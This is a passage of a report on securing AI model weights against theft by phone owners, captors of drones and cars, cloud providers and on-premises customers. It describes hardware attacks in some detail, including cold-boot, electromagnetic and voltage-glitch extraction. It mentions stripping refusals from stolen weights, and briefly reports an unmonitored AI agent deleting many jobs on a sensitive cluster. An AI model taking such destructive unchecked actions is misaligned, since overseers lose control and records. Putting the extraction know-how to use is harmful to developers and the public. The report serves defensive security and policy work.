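The simplest use of a stolen model is the job it was built for. Deng and colleagues give the example of AppLock, an app with about a million downloads that used a model from the company Sensory to check that a face belonged to a live person. The model was in a private format, but nothing checked whether an app was licensed to use it. The researchers say an attacker could copy the model and its software library and use them to build another face-detection app.

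License checks stopped the researchers more often. In 35 of the 47 apps that required authorization, they couldn't query the model because they couldn't obtain a valid license or token.

The owner loses the sales that go to the thief, which may be worth much less than the model cost to build. A company that uses the copy but would never have bought a license costs the owner nothing directly, though it may compete for customers. Watermarks and lawsuits work better against this use than against most others because the copy is in a public product.

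The table assumes an attacker who controls the phone's operating system but can't break into its TEE.

| Use | Access needed | Does encryption stop it? | Does a TEE stop it? | Does a model update stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling the model | Queries, but weights make it faster and more reliable | No, only delays white-box attacks | No, but the attacker has to search by queries | Only until the attacker adapts |
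| Creating hash collisions | The ability to run the function; weights help in matching a chosen hash | No, only delays white-box attacks | No, but it hides the gradient | Old collisions may stop working |
| Adding a hidden trigger | A model the attacker can edit, and users who install the altered app | Only delays it | Only in the genuine app, if the TEE checks the model | No, the altered app doesn't receive it |
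| Learning about training data | Outputs, but weights reveal more | Only delays access to the weights | Partly, as outputs can still reveal something | No, the old copy is unchanged |
| Attacking a larger relative | The small model's weights or outputs, and access to the large model | Only delays access to the weights | Partly, as the attacker can still query the small model | Possibly, if the developer updates the large model |
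| Removing refusals | Weights | Only delays it | Yes | No, the old copy is unchanged |
| Commercial reuse | Weights, or the app's own code for running them | Delays copying, but not reuse through the app | Stops copying, but not reuse through the app | No, but the copy becomes out of date |

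## Models in vehicles, robots and weapons that can be captured

An owner who attacks the model on their phone usually wants the phone to keep working, so they tend to attack through software. Someone who has captured a drone or bought a wrecked car can take the machine apart, ruin it and start again on another. They can also keep it off every network, so the developer can't update it, lock it or notice the attack.

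An army would probably copy an enemy's target-recognition model to defeat the weapon rather than to sell the model. With the weights, it can work out in private which camouflage or decoys fool the weapon, much as attackers use an app's weights to craft adversarial images.

### On the bench

The simplest lab attack on a captured device is to read its storage chips directly, which bypasses the operating system and its passwords. This is enough to copy the model if its file is unencrypted. An attacker can also try a debug port, which engineers use to inspect a chip during development. Manufacturers normally disable these ports before sale, but one that still works may expose everything in memory.

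An attacker who finds only encrypted files can look for the decrypted weights in memory. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (2019) describes probing the wires between the memory and the processor while a model loads. Encrypting the memory hides the weights from such a probe, but the pattern of reads and writes still reveals the network's architecture. NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and other machines that run AI, encrypts its memory by default, according to the company's *Memory Encryption*.

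Boards without memory encryption are vulnerable to cold-boot attacks. In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) attacked a Raspberry Pi single-board computer that was running models on an Intel accelerator. Using equipment that cost less than $10, they chilled the Pi's memory, restarted the board with their own software and copied the data that remained. Intel's tools can encrypt the model files, but that didn't protect the copy in memory.

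The researchers recovered 99.96% of the data at −30 °C and 99% at −20 °C, but only 62% at −10 °C. The six models they copied at −30 °C lost at most 0.5% of their accuracy. At the higher error rates reported in earlier cold-boot studies, the loss could reach 70%, but further training reduced it to under 10%, even without the original training data. Intel recommended using a TEE, which cheap boards may not have.

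Encrypted memory doesn't stop an attacker who measures the processor itself. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights from the electromagnetic signals that two Jetson boards gave off while running an image-recognition network. A processor multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results one step at a time, and each running total slightly affects the signal. The attacker feeds in known inputs, predicts how the signal should vary for each possible value of a weight, and picks the value whose prediction best matches millions of measurements.

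Recovering weights this way is slow. Collecting the measurements took ten days on the older Jetson Nano and one day on the Jetson Orin Nano, and each weight then took five or six minutes to calculate. The researchers recovered 9,564 parameters from the Nano and 316 from the Orin Nano, out of millions in the network. At six minutes each, a million weights would take about 11 years on one machine or six weeks on 100, and a billion would take a thousand times as long.

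On the Orin Nano, the attack stopped after the first layer because the running totals in later layers depend on four weights at once. With 8 bits per weight, that raises the number of guesses from 256 to about 4.3 billion. The researchers lacked the resources to extract the whole network but thought a well-funded company or state could. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, but operators can't do that once a drone has crashed behind enemy lines. Shielding the chip or shuffling the order of the multiplications would make the attack harder, though shuffling may slow the model.

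### Tesla's Autopilot computer

An attacker who can run their own software on the chip has much less to measure. In December 2023, three doctoral students at TU Berlin, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob, showed they could do this on the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot driving system. They used a circuit board from a scrapped car, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*, and tools that cost about 600 euros, according to Notebookcheck.

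The abstract of the Chaos Computer Club talk *Back in the Driver's Seat* says that the attack gave the attackers full control of the system. They could extract its code, users' data and several cryptographic keys, including the one that the board uses to prove its identity to Tesla's servers. The abstract doesn't list a working copy of the driving model among the results.

*Glitching AP4*, the slides for a later talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues on Tesla's next Autopilot computer, explains the method, which was mostly the same for both computers. Secure boot on the Autopilot chip relies on a chain of certificates. Permanent code inside the chip compares the first certificate with a stored fingerprint and stops the boot if they don't match. The researchers replaced that certificate with their own and lowered the chip's voltage for an instant during the comparison. If the timing was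 right, the chip accepted the false certificate and then any software they had signed.

This voltage glitching worked in 292 of 60,083 attempts, or about one in 206. But the equipment made 33 attempts a second, so it succeeded about once every six seconds. The researchers measured this on only one chip.

Won and colleagues estimated that the equipment for an earlier fault attack, which recovered only the last layer of a network, cost over $100,000. The Berlin team's equipment cost much less, probably because they had to disturb only one security check and could then use ordinary software.

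The newer computer, which Tesla introduced in 2023, protects its weights carefully:

1. Tesla's server sends the board encrypted weights, along with a key that only that board can recover.
2. A small processor on the chip recovers the key, encrypts it again under a key tied to the chip and stores it.
3. When Autopilot needs the weights, the chip decrypts them in memory reserved for its AI accelerator, and they never leave that memory.

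The second step is the weak point because the weights' key appears in readable form in the small processor's memory, where someone who has broken secure boot can copy it. Kühnapfel and colleagues list this key among those an attacker can extract and warn that the attack threatens Tesla's software and "especially weights". They don't report running a copied model elsewhere. The chip's root key seemed safe, and they advise also keeping other keys in hardware key slots, which software can't read.

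Tesla can't fix the flaw with an update, because the permanent code and the circuits that the glitch disturbs are part of the chip. It can reduce the damage, for example by blocking a board whose identity key has leaked, encrypting future weights with new keys or making its software use key slots more. But someone who controls the board can refuse the update, and weights they have already decrypted stay readable. Researchers who broke into Tesla's entertainment computer in 2023 said a hardware-based attack would be much harder for the company to revoke, according to Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*.

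A lasting fix requires a new chip that detects sudden changes in voltage or repeats important checks at unpredictable times. The newer computer had no added defenses against glitching, but Tesla probably finished its design before the December 2023 talk.

### Keys that every robot shares

If every robot uses the same key, a mistake in one can expose them all. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) found such a key in the phone app for Unitree's four-legged Go2 robot. The key is the same in every robot and every copy of the app, and it encrypts the messages that set up the robot, including its Wi-Fi password. Someone who extracts it once can read or forge these messages and link a robot to their own account. The key protects the set-up process, so this doesn't show that the robot's AI models are exposed, but a shared key that encrypted the models would fail in the same way.

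Unitree's G1 humanoid protects some of its files with two layers of encryption. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports breaking one layer, which used a fixed key. The other layer, which is tied to the robot's hardware, withstood more than 500 attempts to work out how it transformed the data. The files aren't known to include the robot's AI models. The researchers were also trying to decrypt the files away from the robot, and someone who made a G1 run unauthorized software might not need to break the hardware-tied layer.

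Builders can also leave a standard board in its development settings. NVIDIA's *Security Keys List* notes that the Jetson's software comes with a test key for signing programs that run in the TEE, and that manufacturers must replace it before selling a product. If a company forgets to replace it, its product relies on a key that every other Jetson developer has.

### What examiners found in recovered drones

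The war in Ukraine has given both sides many enemy machines to study. United24 Media's *Secret Note in Downed Shahed Drone Reveals Russia's New Telegram Control Tactics*, citing *The Economist*, describes a secret laboratory in Kyiv that dismantles every drone that crashes in Ukraine. Several of the Russian weapons contained Jetson Orin computers.

Ukraine's Defense Intelligence agency reported finding an AI module in Russia's V2U attack drone in June 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine's intel reveals inside look at Russia’s new V2U strike drone*, 2025). Later that month it found another in a new version of the Shahed drone (Khrystoforov, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, 2025). *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026) reports a third, in the Monokhrom cruise missile.

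The published examinations revealed more about a fourth weapon, the cheap, mass-produced Molniya drone. On July 6, 2026, a Molniya killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. The drone's computer was unencrypted. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, says the drone had no antenna for an operator to control it and that investigators believe it chose its final target itself.

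| Weapon | What examiners reported finding | Did anyone report running its model? |
|---|---|---|
| V2U drone | Jetson Orin on a Chinese-made computer | No |
| Shahed, MS series | Jetson Orin and an infrared camera | No |
| Monokhrom missile | Jetson Orin | No |
| Molniya drone | Jetson Orin, terrain images, and code showing what the drone was trained to attack | No |

DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that the Molniya's code reveals much more than the earlier finds, since a computer module alone doesn't show what the weapon used it for. The drone had no link to an outside computer, so its weights had to be on board. If they were in the same unencrypted storage as the terrain images, the examiners could almost certainly copy them. Neither report says they did, or that they ran the model on another machine.

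The lack of reports of copied models is weak evidence about what Ukraine has recovered. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) explains that the agency publishes its findings to help trace foreign parts and block their supply. Announcing a copied model would do little for that purpose and would prompt Russia to replace the model.

The Molniya's designers don't seem to have used the protection available to them. NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption* describes how a Jetson can encrypt its storage with a key unique to each device. The designers may have decided that encryption wasn't worth the effort for a cheap test weapon, or expected the explosion to destroy the evidence. Meduza reports that some of the AI-equipped drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, so a warhead can't be relied on to destroy the model.

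### US anti-tamper policy

The US military had an anti-tamper policy for weapons long before it put neural networks in them. *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a report by the government's audit office, GAO, traces the policy to 1999 and to the worry that an enemy might study weapons that had been exported, stolen or lost in combat. The current rules, in the Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015, last changed in December 2020), define anti-tamper work as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical information in a weapon, so the work can meet the definition even if an enemy eventually succeeds.

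The level of protection depends on how much damage a compromise would cause and how exposed the weapon will be. The policy covers exported weapons as well as those the US keeps. Each part of the military has to arrange tests by people outside the program that built the weapon. A program's anti-tamper plan includes a plan for managing keys. AcqNotes' *Anti-Tamper* adds that the plan should state how long the protection is meant to delay an enemy and how the military will maintain the weapon.

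It is useful to aim to delay extraction of an AI model for a stated time, since the protection may only have to last until a retrained version is in service. But the new version has to differ enough that decoys designed for the old one no longer work against it.

The policy applies only to information that a program identifies as critical. *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University (DAU), says this normally means capabilities unique to the US military, and that some programs have no such information. An ordinary public model for detecting vehicles probably wouldn't qualify, but one trained on secret sensor recordings might. GAO's earlier *Defense Acquisitions* report, from 2004, found that these decisions were subjective and that different people could disagree about what needed protection.

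### Defenses that can disable the machine

A drone can erase the key that decrypts its model weights when someone opens its case. The usual design keeps the key in a small battery-powered memory and surrounds the electronics with switches, light sensors or a mesh of fine wires to detect tampering. Erasing a 256-bit key is much faster than overwriting gigabytes of weights, and it leaves the encrypted file useless. The drone must also wipe any decrypted weights from its memory, or the attacker can copy them.

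The main danger is that the weapon erases its model's key by mistake. A hard landing, a repair or a flat battery can look like an attack. Suppose an army stores 500 drones for two years, and each has a 0.1% chance per month of losing its key by accident. About 12 will have no usable model when needed. Making the sensors less sensitive reduces that number but makes it easier for a careful attacker to avoid triggering them, especially one who has practiced on other captured drones.

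A simpler option is to keep the key only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. Operators load the key before launch, and it disappears when the battery dies or a crash cuts the power. But a brief power failure in flight also erases the key, and the drone then can't reload its model on its own. A backup battery makes this loss less likely but gives an enemy more time to reach the drone while the key is still in memory.

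Operators can go further and load the model itself for one mission, then remove it when the drone returns. An enemy who captures the drone then gets only that mission's model. But every launch then depends on a loading station, which the enemy can attack and crews may be unable to reach. Crews can also load the wrong model, and a drone diverted to a new task may lack the one it needs.

The last option is to ship a smaller or less capable model, so that less is lost if it is captured. A smaller model may make more mistakes, and an autonomous weapon's mistakes can kill the wrong people. The Molniya crash in Zaporizhzhia shows this danger, though no report attributes it to the size of the drone's model. According to DroneXL, the Molniya failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

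### One drone, three places for the key

Suppose a drone comes down almost undamaged, carrying a 1 GB model encrypted with a strong 256-bit key. Examiners cannot feasibly guess the key, so whether they can decrypt the model depends on where the drone stores the key.

If a drone's decryption key is on the same storage chip as the model, perhaps hidden inside a program, examiners can copy the chip's contents, find the key and decrypt the model on an ordinary computer. They don't need the rest of the drone to work, so they can do this even if fire has destroyed the processor. If every drone uses the same key, they can also decrypt the model files in any others they capture.

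If the decryption key is in the drone's processor chip, examiners who copy the storage get only an encrypted file. They need the original processor in working order, so they can't recover the weights from a drone whose processor was destroyed in the crash. If the processor works, the drone may decrypt the model when they switch it on, because it has to be able to start without a person typing a password. They can then look for the weights in memory. If the memory is encrypted, they can try exploiting a software flaw, glitching the voltage or measuring electromagnetic emissions. Developing the attack may take months and several captured drones.

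If a drone is captured with the power on and the decryption key in volatile memory, the first people to reach it matter more than the laboratory that later examines it, because they may be able to keep it powered. If they do, specialists may be able to extract the key or the decrypted weights from the running system. If the battery runs out first, the key normally disappears within moments and the encrypted weights file stays unreadable, provided no other copy of the key is on board.

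Cold weather or deliberate chilling could give the examiners a little longer. If 0.04% of the bits in memory had changed at random, roughly the error rate at −30 °C in Won and colleagues' test, a 256-bit key would survive intact about 90% of the time. If 1% had changed, the key would survive intact only 8% of the time, but a typical copy would contain just two or three errors, and a computer could quickly try the possible corrections. An operator who relies on volatile memory should therefore make the drone overwrite the key and the weights as soon as it detects a crash, while it still has power.

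## Handing weights to a cloud provider

A cloud provider starts with more access than someone who captures a drone and has to break into its chip. The provider owns the machines that run the model, employs the people who maintain them, and may also sell a competing model. Developers accept this because the providers have the computers and the customers. How safe the weights are depends on who operates the service, who holds the keys and who can log in, and these may be different companies.

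### Who operates the service

Amazon sells Claude in two ways that look similar to customers but differ in who holds the weights. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each model developer, and the developer can't access it. So once Anthropic hands over its weights, it has to rely largely on AWS to detect theft.

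Anthropic runs the Claude Platform on AWS, and its *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes the processing as happening "outside the AWS boundary". According to AWS's documentation, requests may go to Anthropic's "primary cloud", so a cloud provider probably still owns the hardware, while Anthropic's staff administer the software on it.

A developer that rents machines is the provider's customer, so the provider's usual promises about customers' data cover its weights, but on Bedrock the developer is a supplier, and the provider makes those promises to the people who use the model.

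OpenAI's models long reached cloud customers mainly through Microsoft, which runs its own service for them on Azure. Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement in April that lets OpenAI sell all its products through any provider. The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* reports that Amazon's Bedrock began offering OpenAI's models almost immediately, as a limited preview. Bedrock also began offering agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Each agent runs in the customer's environment, but the model runs entirely on Bedrock, so the customer never needs a copy of the weights.

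Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, points out that OpenAI already had a deal with Google Cloud as well. Google also sells Claude on its cloud, through a service that Google operates. Anthropic's position there is much like its position on Bedrock, except that Google's own Gemini models compete directly with Claude. For Gemini itself, the developer and the cloud provider are the same company, so no outside partner holds the weights. (AWS AI Factories and Google Distributed Cloud move such services into customers' own buildings.)

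Public descriptions of these services rarely mention who holds the keys to the weights. The software that runs the model must be able to decrypt them no matter who issues the key, so on Bedrock some AWS system must have access to the decrypted weights. If Anthropic or OpenAI issued the keys from its own server, it could at least refuse the next request for one.

### What the controls protect

Providers' security announcements are mostly about customers' data. Anthropic's *Claude on AWS* says that inputs, outputs and inference (running the model) stay inside the AWS security boundary, but it doesn't mention weights. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS itself stores retained prompts and answers and doesn't share them with the models' developers. AWS also plans to let some customers manage the encryption keys for that stored data, but none of these measures would stop an AWS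 administrator from copying a model.

Encrypted transfer protects weights on the way to the provider, but not after the provider decrypts them. If the provider holds the key, the encryption isn't meant to keep the provider out. Isolated accounts separate the weights from the provider's other customers but don't stop administrators who have powers over every account.

The usual way to limit administrators is to give nobody permanent access. In plans from 2024 that Anthropic (2026) still publishes, an employee who needs the weights has to give a reason, confirm their identity with a physical security key and get a colleague's approval. The access is temporary and covers as little as possible. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a report by the company, lists ten controls on weights, including approval by two people and a fresh login every hour for powerful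 cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten and didn't identify which six.

Requiring two people to approve access stops a lone thief who needs permission, but not a technician who can reach the machine some other way. If both approvers work for the developer, the rule also doesn't restrict the provider's staff, so the provider needs an equivalent safeguard of its own. One option is to build servers that employees can't log in to while a customer's program is running, which is how AWS says it designed its Nitro servers.

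Limiting outgoing data helps protect weights because they are so much larger than the answers a model writes. Suppose a server produces 10,000 tokens a second at about 4 bytes each, which is 40 kilobytes a second, or about 3.5 GB a day. If the network limits outgoing data to that rate, sending out a 1 TB model through that server would take about 289 days. But a thief who controlled 100 such servers could send a different part from each and finish in three days, so the limit has to apply to the site's total outgoing data. The limit would give the customer's data almost no protection, since a confidential contract may be only a few kilobytes.

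Logging mostly helps after an incident, and only if it covers the right people. The August summary describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on an Anthropic cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging the employee's use of AI or monitoring the agents, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake but has no record to check this against. Stolen weights would be harder to notice, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

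Decoys can help detect unauthorized access. Anthropic's 2024 plans include fake model weights that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so any access to them is suspicious. The access logs need to be stored where the provider's administrators can't edit them.

Of these controls, only confidential computing is designed to keep the provider's administrators away from the weights while the model runs. It works best if the developer runs the key server outside the provider's cloud, since a provider that controls both the machine and the key server can change the rules for releasing the key. ANSSI's warning about hostile administrators still applies.

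| Control | Does it protect the customer's data? | Does it protect the weights? | Who can get around it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted transfer | Yes, in transit | Yes, in transit | Anyone with access at the destination |
| Isolated accounts | Yes, including from the developer | From other customers | Administrators above the accounts |
| Temporary access for operators | Yes, if it covers stored prompts | Yes, if it covers the provider's staff | Someone with physical access |
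| Approval by two people | Only if the rule includes it | Yes | Two people working together |
| Limits on outgoing data | Hardly | Yes | A patient thief, or one who carries out a disk |
| Logging | Helps detect misuse | Helps detect copying | Anyone who can alter or avoid the logs |
| Confidential computing | Yes | Yes | Physical attackers, or anyone who exploits a bug in the approved program |

### RAND's security levels

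RAND's 2024 report gives developers and providers a common scale for how strong all this should be. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states' hackers |
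| SL5 | Those same hackers when the theft is a top priority |

RAND based its recommendations mainly on interviews with 32 experts, who sometimes disagreed sharply. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), counts 38 distinct kinds of attack in RAND's report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes attackers at the top of the scale, whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

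RAND's security levels (SLs) are based on which attackers the protections can stop, regardless of who owns the machines. RAND addressed its measures to AI developers, so a provider has to meet them only if the developer insists. If the weights are at SL4 in the developer's own data center but at SL2 in a partner's, a thief can target the partner's copy, so the model is only protected at SL2.

From SL3 upward, RAND calls for interfaces that let people use the weights without being able to copy them. This suits cloud services well, because most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the whole weight file. A provider could answer millions of requests without giving any employee the file. RAND's advice to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems is harder to follow for a developer that sells through three clouds.

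### What developers promise about partners

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It requires a designated official to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The policy sets no separate standard for weights that a partner holds.

According to the August summary, those protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders, nor state attackers who chain together previously unknown flaws. Anthropic added that no leading developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

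Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4 once models can do certain things, such as replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons or automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place.

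Whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders is an important question that people have debated publicly. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong post by Habryka, starts from the premise that weights are no more secure than the companies whose computers hold them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) at the time promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that if an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft approved a theft, that company's own team could physically reach the machines.

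Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the ASL-3 protections cover every cloud environment, but couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy because a May 2025 change had excluded sophisticated insiders. The policy defined these as insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

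Habryka had understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that Karnofsky's reading would raise the number of excluded people from 50–100 to perhaps 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorized access to the weights. He had in mind people with that authorization, although the policy's wording covered access to the machines.

Habryka has the stronger argument about wording, because many data center employees have access to machines without permission to read the weights on them. The practical risk depends on how hard it would be for those employees to get the weights out. Karnofsky guessed that it would be quite difficult, but outsiders can't check because the relevant details are confidential.

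OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework tie security to what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required a "High" standard of security for any model with "High" capability in one of the areas it tracks. The 2025 versions of Google's framework recommended security in line with RAND's levels, from SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. A developer that follows either framework still has to work out what the standard requires of a partner's administrators.

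### Licenses and contracts

A license sets out what a partner may do with a model, but a partner that holds the weights is able to do more than the license permits. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products runs through 2032 and has been non-exclusive since April 2026. The public summary doesn't mention weight files, but Microsoft couldn't run the models on its own service without them. Using the models within the license's terms isn't theft, and OpenAI probably can't withdraw the weights just because it has come to see Microsoft as a rival.

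Contracts also have to cover models made from the original. OpenAI (2026) announced in February that it and Amazon would develop customized models for Amazon's own applications. A customized model can carry most of the original's abilities, so a contract that protected only the original file would leave much of its value unprotected. A careful developer would also have the contract list the permitted sites and uses, allow inspections, and require the partner to report break-ins promptly and delete the weights when the deal ends. Deletion is hard to prove because the developer can't search the partner's machines for copies it doesn't know about.

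The threat of a lawsuit deters a large company more than it deters most thieves, because the company has so much to lose. In an exchange that Habryka reproduces, Max Hodak argued that Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain, and that executives could go to prison. Habryka also thought an attempt was unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6% that one of the three companies would find it worth the risk within a year. But he cited Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a crime committed with even less to gain.

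Habryka also sketched a case in which theft might pay. In it, 30% of a company's value depends on having the best model, and stealing weights makes the company 10 percentage points more likely to have it. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the theft pays only if the penalty would be less than 30% of the company's value. The result therefore depends mainly on the chance of detection. If that chance were 1%, the theft would pay, at least on paper, whatever the penalty, since a company can't lose more than all its value.

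None of this deters an employee who sells a copy to a foreign government, and a court can't make a published file secret again.

### Sending weights abroad

Customers' privacy rules can increase the number of countries that hold a model's weights. A bank may have to keep its data in one country, and if the model must process the data there, the weights must be there too. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) describes how Bedrock automatically spreads requests for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models across several Regions, AWS's name for its groups of data centers. A customer can choose worldwide routing or keep requests within one area, such as the United States. Every Region that answers requests needs a copy of the weights.

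The US government has considered treating such copies as exports. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from allied countries. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would repeal the rule.

An export rule could restrict sending copies of the weights abroad without restricting use of the model over the internet. Under such a rule, a developer could still serve foreign customers from domestic servers, but would need permission to give the weights to a cloud provider abroad.

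Such rules can stop a developer from sending weights to a country where local officials or staff might seize them, but they don't make the remaining sites safer.

### Ten sites

Suppose a developer sends its weights to ten sites, and each has a 1% chance of losing them in a given year. If the sites' risks are independent, the chance that all ten keep them is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. That leaves a 9.6% chance that at least one site loses them, which would be enough to expose the weights.

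Real sites aren't independent. Ten data centers run by one provider may share the same administrators, software and login system, so a single break-in could expose all of them. In the extreme case, where all the sites are breached together or not at all, the yearly risk is back to 1%. The true risk for ten equally secure sites should lie between 1% and 9.6%. Using several providers reduces the overlap, which helps keep a service running when one fails but gives a thief more separate chances.

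Some sites are also less secure than others, and thieves can choose which to attack. If nine sites each had a 0.1% risk of theft and a tenth had a 5% risk, the total risk would be 5.9%, and dropping the tenth site would cut it to 0.9%. Anthropic warned in August that its weights become harder to protect as it adds computers from providers whose security is at different stages of development. It also expects thieves to want the weights more as it makes other ways of copying a model harder, so a 1% risk this year may rise in later years.

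Attackers can get in through a partner. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. They had black-box access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks but did not get any weights. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of finding out.

The calculation also assumes that the developer's own site is at least as safe as the provider's, which may be wrong. A large cloud provider has guarded buildings, custom hardware and security teams that see attacks on thousands of customers, while a young AI company may have none of these. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

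That is a good argument for moving weights to a provider, but it is weaker if the developer also keeps a copy. Suppose the developer's own site has a 3% yearly risk of theft and the provider's has 0.5%. Moving the weights cuts the risk from 3% to 0.5%, while keeping them in both places raises it to about 3.5%. Moving them also doesn't remove all of the developer's own weaknesses. As long as its staff can log in to the provider's machines and approve the release of keys, someone who takes over their accounts may be able to reach the weights, however secure the provider's building is.

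## Running closed models on a customer's premises

Some customers won't send their data to a cloud provider, so the developer has to let them run the model on their own premises. The customer, such as a bank or ministry, then controls the room the model runs in and sometimes owns the server. The developer has to keep the weights secret from a customer who can open the machine.

### Why customers want the model in their building

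Customers run closed models on their own premises mainly because of rules about where their data may go. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, explains that organizations under such rules could use only open-source models, and usually had to assemble the software and hardware themselves. Dave Driggers, who runs the cloud company Cirrascale, said in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that regulators expect a bank to decide where everything is. He said companies had also realized that employees give away private information in their prompts, and that the answers can be just as revealing. Some customers want steady response times, which a shared service can't promise, and others work in countries that don't let data leave and where Google has no data center.

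Companies have only recently been able to run closed models on their own premises. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first leading closed model to allow this, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI didn't support it for their latest models. Claude became available on customers' premises in December 2026.

In a cloud, confidential computing mostly protects a customer's data from the owner of the machine. When a closed model runs on the customer's premises, the customer owns the machine, and the developer's weights need protection from the customer. VAST Data (2026), which sells data storage systems, notes that model developers are often unwilling to put their weights where another organization's administrators could inspect them.

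The model's owner and the customer therefore need different keys. Google plans to offer Gemini in Google Cloud Dedicated, a service for Europe and elsewhere that local partners operate. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that customers or partners can keep their main encryption keys outside Google's systems. Those keys protect the customer's data from Google but don't protect Gemini's weights, whose keys Google has to keep from the customer.

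### From encrypted file to running model

The general design extends attested key release, which the first section described, to a server with GPUs in someone else's building:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them over a network or on a drive.
2. The server starts a program in a TEE that loads and runs models. The processor signs an attestation of that program, and the GPU signs one showing that its own protection is on.
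3. A key server checks both attestations and releases the model's key to the program.
4. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and moves them to the GPU through an encrypted channel.
5. The model runs. When the server loses power, the decrypted weights disappear and the process starts again from the second step.

The encrypted file can sit on ordinary disks, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can copy it and wait years for the key to leak or the encryption to fail. The customer can also read the program that loads the model, so that program can't contain any secrets.

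The GPU can join the protected area in two ways. More commonly, the main processor decrypts the weights in its own TEE, encrypts them again for the GPU and sends them across. This needs two TEEs, and the weights are readable in both. In the stricter arrangement, only the GPU receives the key and the main processor passes along data it can't read, so an attacker has fewer places to look for readable weights.

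The location of the key server matters more here than in a cloud. If the developer runs it elsewhere, the customer's server needs a connection to it. A key server in the customer's building works without an outside connection, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that whoever controls a key server's machine can technically decrypt the weights if only software policies protect the key server. A third option is to generate and keep the key inside the TEE. This keeps the key off other machines, but many TEEs have no lasting storage, so a power cut can destroy it.

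The key server also has to stop releasing keys to versions of the loading program with known security flaws. Suppose the developer finds a bug in version 3 and releases version 4. A customer who kept version 3 can start it again, obtain the key and use the bug to copy the weights. The attestation is genuine, because the customer's server really is running version 3. To prevent this, the developer has to remove version 3's fingerprint from the key server's list of approved programs, which is easy unless the key server is one the developer can't reach.

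Even an up-to-date program needs checking, because whoever compiles it could add something that isn't in the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that always produces an identical file, so that the developer and the customer can each compile the program and compare results. This check protects the weights from the customer and the customer's data from the developer.

### What the vendors describe

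Public accounts of real products cover only parts of this design. The most detailed account is of the connected version of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, Google's service for running its cloud software in other organizations' buildings. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* states that one purpose is to "protect model weights and prompt data in use".

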